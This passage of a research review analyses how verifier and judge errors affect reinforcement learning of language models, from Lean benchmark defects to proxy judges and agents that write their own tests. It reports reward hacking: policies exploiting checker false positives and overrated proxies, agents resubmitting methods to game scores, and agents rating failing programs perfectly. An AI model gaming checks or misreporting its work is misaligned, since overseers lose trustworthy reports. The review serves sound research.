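The judges often made the same mistakes. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

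$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth $9/(1+8\times0.391) = 2.18$ independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine language-model judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member and about 94 percent for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. People often disagree about these sentences too, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli again found that the panel was worth only about two independent votes when the judges compared pairs of chatbot answers. Taking a majority vote therefore helps a panel of language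 models much less than it helps a verifier that makes independent random mistakes on repeated checks.

### Formal proofs

Proof checkers seem to avoid all these problems. In the language Lean, a small core program called the kernel verifies that every step of a proof follows from the rules, so a person does not have to read the proof, however long it is.

Lean's kernel checks a proof of the statement as somebody wrote it in Lean, which may differ from the intended problem. For example, Lean defines $3-5$ as 0 when both are natural numbers. A translator who declares $a$ and $b$ as natural numbers and writes $a-b+b=a$ has written a false statement, because $3-5+5$ equals 5, so no policy can earn the reward for proving it. If the translator instead assumes that a number is both greater than 10 and less than 5, any conclusion follows, and a policy can earn the reward without solving the intended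 problem.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks. The checks flagged 4,833 possible defects. A program could confirm 398 of these, including false statements and statements with impossible conditions. They also found translations that left out a condition or made the problem easier. Correcting the defects raised some scores and lowered others.

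Translation errors also affect training. The proof checker in the voting experiments relied on automatic translations of the answers into Lean, and Gupta and Joshi report that 84.5 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. A developer who uses Lean can stop paying people to read proofs, but still needs someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean to read each new statement.

### The signal strength J

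How much an error rate matters depends on what it does to the reward. Let $\rho_+$ be the false-positive rate and $\rho_-$ the false-negative rate. A right answer earns an average reward of $1-\rho_-$, and a wrong one earns $\rho_+$. The difference is the signal strength,

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. For the 500 mathematics problems above, $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model judge.

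If the policy is right with probability $s$, the average reward is $m = \rho_+ + Js$. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves

$$\text{right: } (1-\rho_-) - m = J(1-s), \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho_+ - m = -Js.$$

With a perfect checker, these values would be $1-s$ and $-s$, so random errors multiply both by $J$. This weakens the update but does not change its direction as long as $J$ is positive.

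GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. As Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers becomes

$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}.$$

This depends on which errors the checker makes as well as on $J$. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on programming problems and added random errors to its rewards. A strict checker rejected 70 percent of correct programs, and a lenient one accepted 70 percent of incorrect programs. The middle rows of the table apply the formula to a policy that is right 20 percent of the time, and the last row gives the measured accuracy after training.

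| | Strict checker | Lenient checker | No added errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| False-negative rate | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| $J$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Average reward, $m$ | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Advantage gap | 1.26 | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| Accuracy after training | 16.0% | 14.6% | 20.8% |

The model started at 12.8 percent, so it improved with both checkers, but more with the strict one. Out of 100 programs, the strict checker would accept 6, all correct. The lenient one would accept 76, including 56 wrong ones, so its acceptance would be a much less informative training signal for the policy.

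The formula overstates the strict checker's advantage because it assumes large groups. With the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, the strict checker would reject every program in 61 percent of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. Correcting for this gives gaps of about 0.73 and 0.61, which still favour the strict checker and are consistent with the small difference in accuracy.

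Rad and colleagues instead attribute the result to how fast errors disappear late in training. This explanation fails because their theory predicts faster late progress without false negatives, which would favour the lenient checker. The model also never reached that stage, since it was still wrong about 85 percent of the time when training ended. Strictness helps most while right answers are rare, because the two gaps in the table would swap if a policy were right 80 percent of the time.

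### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The formula for $J$ assumes that the checker's errors are random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, define errors as random if their probability may depend on whether the answer is right, but not on anything else about the question or the response. The policy cannot learn to cause such errors.

Random errors mostly slow learning, because they weaken the update without changing its direction. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards on 40 percent of questions lowered a Qwen model's final score only from 75.9 to 72.0 percent. But a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30 percent, so $J$ does not fully predict how errors affect training. Real training runs have a fixed budget, so slower learning often produces a worse model.

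Systematic errors depend on the question or the response. Suppose a checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, and one of eight rollouts contains it while the other seven fail. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a right answer would have received. The policy then gives more answers of this kind, so the false-positive rate rises during training.

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of checker errors using long decimal sums. A program can compute the true answers, so they could introduce errors into the checker and still measure real accuracy. With a correct checker, their models improved from about 20 to 90 percent accuracy. With systematic false negatives, the models took longer but usually reached a similar level, because they learned to avoid what triggered the rejections. For instance, when the checker rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen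 model learned to answer in Chinese.

False positives did more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close, accuracy rose for a while and then levelled off. After about 50 updates, nearly every response earned the reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. When the checker accepted any response with a certain irrelevant feature, final accuracy depended on the feature. Gupta and Joshi report 64.3 percent for one feature and 0.6 percent for another, compared with 85.6 percent for a correct checker.

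To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculate what they call the conditional advantage of a feature $t$,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses with the feature and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that response $y$ would get from a correct checker. If the policy is right 20 percent of the time, a right answer has a true advantage of about +2 and a wrong one about −0.5. A feature whose responses are right 40 percent of the time then has a conditional advantage of +0.5, and one whose responses are right 10 percent of the time has −0.25. Rewarding a common feature with a positive value tended to produce a plateau, because the policy also learned some useful habits. Rewarding a common feature with a negative value tended to cause collapse.

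A checker with a lower error rate does not always train a better model. Checkers that accepted near misses only above or only below the true answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted both. But the models trained with them did worse, probably because the reward pushed all their estimates in one direction.

Zhang's experiment, in which the errors came from a real test suite, shows that weak tests do not always ruin training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 updates with the original tests, and again with the extra ones. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new problems the two versions differed by only 0.20 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. In the largest category of error, all 55 programs were different, so there was no single trick for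 the model to learn. A larger model or a longer run might still lead to exploitation of the tests.

### Why an audit goes out of date

Most audits test a checker on a fixed set of outputs, but training changes the outputs. If a type of wrong answer that the checker accepts appears once in 1,000 responses, an audit of 200 random responses would miss it 82 percent of the time, but training can make it common.

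Error rates also change as models get stronger. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a model judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from strong ones, presumably because strong models make more convincing mistakes. *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that rule-based checkers also became less reliable, because stronger models solve harder problems whose answers are harder to compare. Neither study followed one checker through a training run, and Gupta and Joshi list the lack of such studies as a research gap. Rajan's results also suggest that checkers are less reliable with stronger models, since the newer model found more than twice as many weaknesses on the same 49 tasks with unchanged tests.

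The training record cannot replace new audits. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing a situation in which every answer the checker accepts is right with one in which some are wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so the policy receives the same updates and writes the same answers. Because the two training records are identical, no program that has only the record can distinguish the two situations. An engineer who reads the answers may well spot the mistakes, but only by using knowledge of the task that the record does not contain.

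Moya and colleagues then trained a small model on a task where the checker looked at only part of each answer. They had already taught the model both right answers and wrong ones that the checker would accept. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the model's answers, but only 2.2 percent were right. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2 percent of the model's answers were right. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2 percent. These numbers are a best case for auditing because the researchers had made the flaw unusually easy to exploit and their audits contained no mistakes.

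Egashira and colleagues needed a larger number of trusted checks. When they used a correct checker on one update in ten, training that would have plateaued was mostly just delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second update. Over 500 updates of 256 rollouts each, checking half the updates takes 64,000 trusted judgements. If experts made them at the $50 each used in the earlier illustration, they would cost $3.2 million, and RLVR would lose much of its cost advantage.

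### SWE-bench Verified

The history of SWE-bench Verified shows that careful human review does not settle for long whether an automatic checker is reliable. SWE-bench appeared in 2023, with tests taken from real software projects. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in total, and kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another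 18.8 percent, they tested features that were not in the description. The remaining flawed problems had other faults.

The 59.4 percent applies to problems that a strong model kept failing, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even if every other problem were sound, about 82 of the 500 would be flawed. These flaws are mostly false negatives, while Rajan found false positives in the same benchmark. The same test suite can produce both kinds of error, for example if it requires an irrelevant name and also misses a real bug.

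Better models helped to reveal flaws in the tests. When models rarely fix bugs, a bug whose test rejects correct fixes looks merely difficult. Once models fix most of the other bugs, the remaining failures attract attention.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. New tests cannot solve that problem, so developers also need new tasks. The environment in which agents work can also be flawed. In 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, noted that agents had found information about later versions of the code in the project's history.

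OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later estimated in an audit that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken. According to Rajan, the maintainers then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan tested 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that wrong solutions still passed on 23 of them.

At $110 an hour, those 404 hours would cost about $44,000, or $61 for each original task. That is much less than a new task costs, and automation can reduce it further. Rajan's checks on SWE-bench Verified cost less than $15 in model calls. But the checks relied on fixes that programmers had already written and tested, and an expense report or a legal brief rarely comes with anything similar.

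A developer can plan for this cost by deciding how often and how precisely to audit. Suppose 5 percent of the rollouts that a checker accepts are wrong. Estimating that share to within about 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes a random sample of about 456 accepted rollouts. At $50 per rollout, the audit would cost $22,800. Four such audits during training would cost $91,200 per task type, about a third of the $270,000 for the environment and tasks in the earlier illustration. The developer can reuse the environment for the next model but will have to pay for new audits, because that model will make different mistakes.

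## Experiments on tasks that only experts can judge

In coding and mathematics, an auditor can usually establish eventually whether a checker was right, but a short story has no right answer, so expert opinion is the only standard. A developer who wants to train a model to write stories therefore has to pay experts for their opinions, and the cost depends on how many are needed.

### Training against a proxy judge

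Ye and Benton measured this by training Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan the best first experiment for an AI safety research proposal. Stronger models stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for stories and Opus 4.5 for plans. They wrote a critique of each piece and then scored it from 0 to 100.

Training directly on those scores raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, using on the order of 100,000 judged samples. Further training made the outputs collapse into a few patterns, so Ye and Benton stopped it manually and treated the result as the best achievable.

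Their cheaper method uses a proxy judge, a model about as strong as the policy, to score every rollout, while the expert scores only a sample. The policy learns to produce work that the proxy overrates, and within a few hundred updates the expert's scores start to fall while the proxy's keep rising. Training then pauses while the expert critiques a batch of the policy's current work and the developer uses the critiques to improve the proxy. Stopping promptly matters because Ye and Benton found the damage difficult to reverse.

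They report the results as performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{start}}},$$

where each $S$ is an average expert score: after training with the cheaper method, before any training, and after training on the expert's scores throughout. A method that raised story scores by 19.5 points would recover half of the 39-point gap. In the table, "saving" is how many times fewer expert judgements a method used than full supervision.

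| Proxy judge | Stories, gap recovered | Stories, saving | Plans, gap recovered | Plans, saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Prompt with a rubric | up to 35% | 50 times | up to 35% | 30 times |
| Fine-tuned, smaller batches | about 80% | up to 20 times | 100% | 10 times |
| Fine-tuned, larger batches | 100% | 3 times | 100% | – |

### Prompting and fine-tuning

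To write a rubric, a strong model read ten of the expert's critiques alongside the proxy's attempts to grade the same work. For stories, the system produced 20 rubrics and averaged the scores from the three that best matched the expert's judgements of 800 stories. Choosing a rubric therefore took far more expert judgements than writing one. The expert also judged 100 stories after every 50 updates to check whether quality had started to fall. Each update used 64 stories, so this check alone took one expert judgement for every 32 training stories.

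The rubrics helped with stories, but almost all of the improvement came in the first round. For plans they did no better than the original prompt, which recovered 39 percent of the gap when training stopped in time. The 30-fold saving in that setting is therefore little evidence for rubrics. Ye and Benton also tried sending the expert the samples on which the proxy was least certain or most wrong, but this did no better than choosing at random. Choosing labels carefully had helped Wang and colleagues in mathematics, where a label establishes whether an answer is correct. A rubric has to generalise from ten critiques, and two rubrics written from the same ten could differ more than the selection methods did.

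Fine-tuning changes the proxy's weights so that the proxy reproduces the expert's critiques and scores. For stories, fine-tuning on 20,000 judgements at the start and 10,000 at each update recovered the whole gap. With 3,000 at the start and 1,500 at each update, it recovered about 80 percent of the gap, and training became unstable in later rounds. For plans, the smaller batches recovered the whole gap.

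Fine-tuning requires many critiques, though. In the story setting, fine-tuning on a small number of critiques made the proxy agree with the expert less than it had before, and Ye and Benton recommend a first batch of thousands. A developer with 200 critiques would do better to put some of them in a prompt.

The later batches were also necessary, because a proxy goes out of date as the policy changes. Ye and Benton saved the proxy after each round and used each version to train a new policy from scratch. The versions from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the version trained only on the untrained policy's stories did not.

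Ye and Benton also tried measuring how well the proxy agrees with the expert before training, which might let a developer skip some of this work. They used the correlation between the advantages that the two judges would assign, and measuring it cleanly took about 1,000 judgements. Among similar proxies, those with a higher correlation were the better choice, but in some rounds the expert's scores fell even though the correlation was positive.

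### Written feedback and bare scores

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many judgements as the larger fine-tuning runs. The policy began exploiting it within 200 updates in every round. Each new batch brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon fell again. A proxy trained on the critiques without the scores recovered about 80 percent of the gap using the smaller batches, as much as one trained on both.

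A critique contains more information than a number. If a story gets 62 out of 100, the proxy can attribute the score to the story's length or its choice of adjectives. If the expert writes that the ending contradicts the second scene, the proxy can apply that reason to stories quite unlike the ones it was given. The extra information probably explains much of the difference, but the score-only proxy also produced its number directly, while the others wrote out an assessment before scoring. Some of the robustness may come from that extra reasoning.

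If written feedback is what matters, an expert's time is more productive than the earlier estimates assumed, because reading the story takes most of the effort and the score adds little. But a person needs longer to write a useful critique than to choose a number, whereas Opus produced pages of criticism on demand.

### A language model as the expert

That is one of several reasons why results with Opus as the stand-in expert are hard to transfer to people. Opus applied the same instructions to every story, and its repeated scores for one story varied by only 4 or 5 points. Human experts differ from one another much more. Opus also writes critiques in a form that other language models can easily imitate. In the experiments on plans, the expert, the proxy and the policy all came from Anthropic.

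The full-supervision result has the same weakness. The 39-point gain means Opus 4.1 judged Qwen's stories far more favorably than before, but no person checked whether the stories were better. Recovering 100 percent of the gap means getting equally favorable judgments from Opus at lower cost. The experiment is still a fair test of how efficiently a proxy can learn one judge's preferences. Ye and Benton acknowledge the simplification. They tested only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

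### One checkable flaw at a time

Another way to save expert time is to replace an overall verdict with smaller questions that don't need an expert to answer. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short biographies. Checking every claim in a biography is accurate but takes a lot of work. Instead, a second model, the critic, picks one claim that it predicts is wrong, and an outside validator checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic earns the reward if the claim is false, and the writer earns it if the claim is true.

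The method works because a biography is fully correct only if its weakest claim is correct. If $R(a,c)$ is 1 when output $a$ passes check $c$ and 0 when it fails, then

$$\prod_{c} R(a,c) = \min_{c} R(a,c),$$

and a perfect critic would need only one check per biography to find that minimum. A real critic misses some errors, so Wu and colleagues train it together with the writer, which keeps it looking for the mistakes that the writer currently makes.

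Checking only some of the claims in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B raised the share of correct claims from 65 to 89 percent, with 76,800 calls to the validator. Checking every claim took 438,949 calls and reached 87 percent. The saving was smaller for four-sentence biographies, which have fewer claims to skip. A reward model that scored each biography as a whole reached only 72 percent.

The critic reduces the number of checks, but each one still needs a trustworthy checker. In the coding experiments, a program has to run each test that the critic proposes. For an experiment plan, the critic might object that the control group is too small, and an expert would have to decide whether the objection is right. Each decision may take less time than a full review, but 76,800 decisions at two minutes each would take one person more than a year of full-time work. The method also assumes that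 work with no identifiable faults is good, but a biography can pass every check and still be dull.

### A model that ranks its own answers

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) removed the outside check from training. Qwen3-8B writes four answers to a prompt and compares every pair four times, with the order swapped in half of the comparisons. An answer's reward is essentially the share of comparisons it wins. To stop the model from favouring longer answers, the method ignores pairs whose lengths differ by more than about 20 percent. The model also learns to judge, earning +1 for each comparison that agrees with the overall ranking and −1 for each that contradicts it.

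After a few dozen updates, the SERL model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general questions, had risen from 52.4 to 59.9 percent. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries and stories with those of models trained by other self-improvement methods. It chose the SERL model's summaries in 55 to 60 percent of comparisons with the three closest rivals, and its stories in 50.5 percent of comparisons with the strongest rival, effectively a tie.

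The only outside validation therefore comes at the end, from another language model, which makes the errors typical of such judges. Nothing in training would correct a consistent preference in the model. If it always picks the more flattering answer, its comparisons agree with the ranking and earn full reward. Majority voting has the same weakness, and in the voting experiments accuracy collapsed only after several hundred updates. A run of a few dozen updates may be too short to show a similar collapse.

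Ou and colleagues also trained a summariser on an automatic metric, the word overlap between its summaries and human-written ones. GPT-4o judged the self-ranking model's summaries better in 99 percent of comparisons with this summariser's, which were about a fifth as long. Training on a poor metric can evidently give worse results than training on a model's own rankings.

### Automated alignment researchers

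Better metrics can make a research task look much more like bug fixing. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents looked for training methods to correct bad behaviour in small open models. The experiment covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measured, including deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's false belief.

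Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. For each benchmark $b$, the score measures how much of the distance to a perfect result the method covered,

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b},$$

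and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 90 percent of the distance on one benchmark and 10 percent on another gets 30 percent instead of 50, and a method that fails to improve any one of them gets zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Most of the selected methods did well in simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise, so the variety of metrics mattered.

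Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers with published work on these failures to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because each person had one attempt, without seeing any results, whereas the agents' score is the highest of roughly 150, some of which were high by chance. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They also tried starting the agents from the researchers' ideas, which made no difference.

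In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that was used to calculate the score, so this is weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks.

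A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

People had already done much of the supervision in this experiment when they built the benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues validated each one before using it. They point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have written a benchmark.

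### Choosing between research proposals

Later the same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a research task that has no such score. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model must pick the one an experienced researcher preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60 percent of the time. *TASTE* estimates that a human expert would be right 77 percent of the time.

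Building the benchmark showed that expert opinions can be unreliable. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals agreed with those of the other pair of researchers only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only the strongly held preferences with a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, for which agreement was 77 percent.

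That figure therefore applies to people judging relatively clear cases. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix. But 23 percent came from different expectations about what an experiment would find, and 21 percent from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

The models made some avoidable mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

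A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* had given neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a proper chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48 percent at its lowest setting to 60 percent at its highest. Every other frontier model that Baig and colleagues tested scored so close to 50 percent that it could have been guessing.

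### How a metric helps

Opus 4.8, the model used for the successful automated researchers, performed at a level statistically indistinguishable from chance on TASTE. So a more capable model can't explain the difference between the two August results.

A metric lets an agent succeed without good judgement about what to try. Suppose one idea in 50 works, and the agent cannot tell which. If it tries only one idea, it has a 2 percent chance of success. If it tests 150, the chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or about 95 percent. Each failed test takes half an hour on one GPU. In TASTE, the model has to choose before anyone has run anything, with only its own judgement to check the choice.

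Other work fits this explanation. *TasteVal* (2026) tests research judgement in settings where experiments return a score, and the best model beat the expert baseline. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments based on recent papers about language processing. A separate program then attempted every one. Three model auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The proposers' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourite more often than random picks would, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiments the models had written first.

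No experiment has cleanly tested this explanation. The two August studies differ in task as well as metric, since one asked models to produce methods and the other asked them to predict people's preferences. The agents also worked on failures with a large literature to borrow from, and 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy used one general approach. A direct test would have a model judge the same proposals with and without the chance to try them.

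Researchers also disagree about which part of judgement models lack. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 model-written proposals with papers the same research communities later published. Models found the directions that people were pursuing but were worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, report nearly the opposite in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. The different subjects or the different comparisons could explain the disagreement.

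Researchers also have to decide what to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that automating tasks with a numeric score would not replace researchers, but would free them to design new metrics and decide which are worth raising. If they choose badly, the results may not show it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research on tasks that are hard to supervise can convince both people and agents despite systematic errors that neither notices. A higher score on a flawed benchmark would make them more confident in such research.

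### Expert judgements per task type

Ye and Benton's experiments give the best available estimate of how many judgements one new task type of this kind needs. The 50-fold saving corresponds to about 3,000 judgements, so full supervision of the story writer took around 150,000. On that basis, recovering 80 percent of the gap took about 7,500 judgements, or $375,000 at the $50 per judgement assumed earlier. Recovering all of it took about 50,000, or $2.5 million. For plans, full recovery took roughly 10,000 judgements, or $500,000. In the same illustration, a checkable task type cost $270,000 in total before audits.

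Human experts would probably have to supply more judgements than Opus did, because they agree less. Suppose two experts each pick the better of two proposals with probability $q$, independently of each other. They agree with probability $a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and the signal strength of one expert's choice is

$$J = 2q - 1 = \sqrt{2a - 1}.$$

$J$ is 0.6 at 68 percent agreement and about 0.25 at 53 percent. Random errors multiply the useful part of an update by $J$ without shrinking the noise, so the number of judgements needed grows roughly as $1/J^2$. The 7,500 judgements would become 21,000 at 68 percent agreement (about 2.8 times as many) and 125,000 at 53 percent (about 17 times as many). In the worse case, most of the saving from the proxy would be gone.

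This is only a rough guide, because it treats a critique as a single choice and assumes that the experts share a standard of quality, which they sometimes do not. Confident judgements after discussion also take a lot of time to collect. In TASTE, they made up only 65 of 353 comparisons. The ratings and discussions took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or nearly an hour for each pair that reached the benchmark.

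It is unknown how many more judgements additional task types would require. If nothing learned on one type carries over to another, 1,000 types at 7,500 judgements each would need 7.5 million judgements, or about 600 years of full-time work at ten minutes each. Carry-over could reduce that a great deal. Much of the first batch may teach a proxy how to criticise in general, so a proxy that has learned to judge stories might need only a few hundred more critiques to judge film scripts. But Ye and Benton trained a separate proxy for each of their two tasks and did not test either proxy on the other task.

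## Studies of agents that write their own acceptance tests

Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents will have to learn to judge their own progress on any kind of task, because people cannot keep redesigning the training process every time the tasks change.

### The case for handing over evaluation

Liu and van der Schaar base their proposal on metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. An athlete who takes up a new sport works out which skills carry over, plans some drills, and drops the ones that stop helping. Similarly, they want agents to assess their own abilities, decide what to practise and how, and check whether the practice worked. In most self-improving systems, people make these decisions in advance by fixing the pool of tasks, the training method and the measure of success.

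They expect such fixed loops to break down when the tasks or the agent change. A loop that trains a model on reasoning that led to a known answer is no use where nobody knows the answers, so people have to design another loop for that domain, and another for the next. A training process that suited a weak model may also do little for a strong one, just as simple corrections help a beginner but not an expert. They cite Song and colleagues' finding that self-training loses its effect once a model's ability to produce answers exceeds its ability to check them.

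The argument about changing tasks is hard to dispute, because every new task type requires more human work. The example about changing agents supports a different conclusion. The weak part of Song and colleagues' loop was the model's own judgement, and giving the model control of the whole loop would have left it relying on that same poor judgement.

Liu and van der Schaar compare several existing systems to support their case. In STaR, a model trains on its own successful reasoning, but people supply the answers and decide how tasks reach the model. Voyager, an agent that plays the building game Minecraft, chooses its own next task and stores each skill it learns as code. It outperformed a version that followed a curriculum designed by experts. This is good evidence for letting an agent choose what to practise, but weaker evidence for letting it decide whether it has improved, because anyone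 can measure progress in Minecraft by counting things such as the items the agent has crafted.

Liu and van der Schaar call these observations preliminary. They do not recommend full autonomy, because an agent left to itself might get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. They prefer to divide the work, for example by having people set the goals and limits while the agent manages its learning within them. They leave open which parts of evaluation an agent can safely take over.

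### Ten rounds of rewriting a program and its tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent writes its own acceptance tests. Each agent wrote and rewrote an ordinary program that played an Atari video game, while the agent's own weights never changed.

An agent started with a weak program and a file of tests. In each of ten rounds, it read the current code, the test results and other visible feedback, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests. The self-score is the program's score on the agent's own tests, from 0 to 1, and is usually the share of tests passed. With no protection in place, each new version replaced the old one whether or not the program played better.

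Guo and colleagues measured the true score separately, as the average points over 30 complete games that the agent never saw. The conditions in these games differed from those the agent had practised in. For example, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which penalises programs that depend on exact timing.

Seven models each worked on five games. The table shows two of the models, with self-scores in brackets.

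| Game | Random play | Human reference | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 (1.00) | 7.9 (0.91) |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 (1.00) | −16.2 (0.90) |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 271.8 (1.00) | 282.3 (0.86) |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.0 (1.00) | 71.3 (0.70) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 879.0 (1.00) | 1,572.3 (0.81) |

Across all 35 combinations of model and game, the models scored their own programs at 0.70 or higher, yet 15 of the programs did worse than random play and none reached the human reference. GPT-5.5 gave its programs perfect scores in all five games, including Pong, where its program got the worst possible result. Gemini-3-Flash's programs did better than GPT-5.5's in every game, but it gave them lower scores.

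A program can have a self-score of 1.00 and score 7.4 points in Breakout because the two numbers measure different things. A test might check that the paddle moves left when the ball is to its left, and a program can pass that test every time but still move the paddle too late to reach the ball. However, an agent cannot tell from a self-score that stays near 1.00 whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before. In one unprotected Breakout run by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the true score rose to 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The self-score stayed close to 1.00 throughout, while the agent twice replaced a program with a much worse one.

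Some of the gap comes from the changed conditions. A human tester who did not know that the game might repeat an action would probably not have tested for it either. The experiment therefore combines two problems that real agents often face together: they set themselves easy tests, and they lack information about where their programs will run.

### A limit on any gate that uses the agent's evidence

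A more careful agent might use everything it can observe, not just its test scores. Guo and colleagues state a bound on how much this can help.

Suppose a gate decides whether to accept each new version, using only evidence visible to the agent, such as the code, test results and feedback. Let $P_+$ be the distribution of that evidence when the new version is at least as good as the old one, and $P_-$ the distribution when it is worse. The gate rejects the new version whenever the evidence falls in some set $R$. It therefore rejects good versions with probability $\alpha = P_+(R)$ and accepts bad ones with probability $\beta = 1 - P_-(R)$. Adding the two gives

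$$\alpha + \beta = 1 - \bigl[P_-(R) - P_+(R)\bigr] \ge 1 - \text{TV}(P_+, P_-).$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. Since $R$ is one such event, the difference in brackets cannot exceed TV. The bound also covers a gate that decides partly at random, because such a gate is a mixture of fixed rules.

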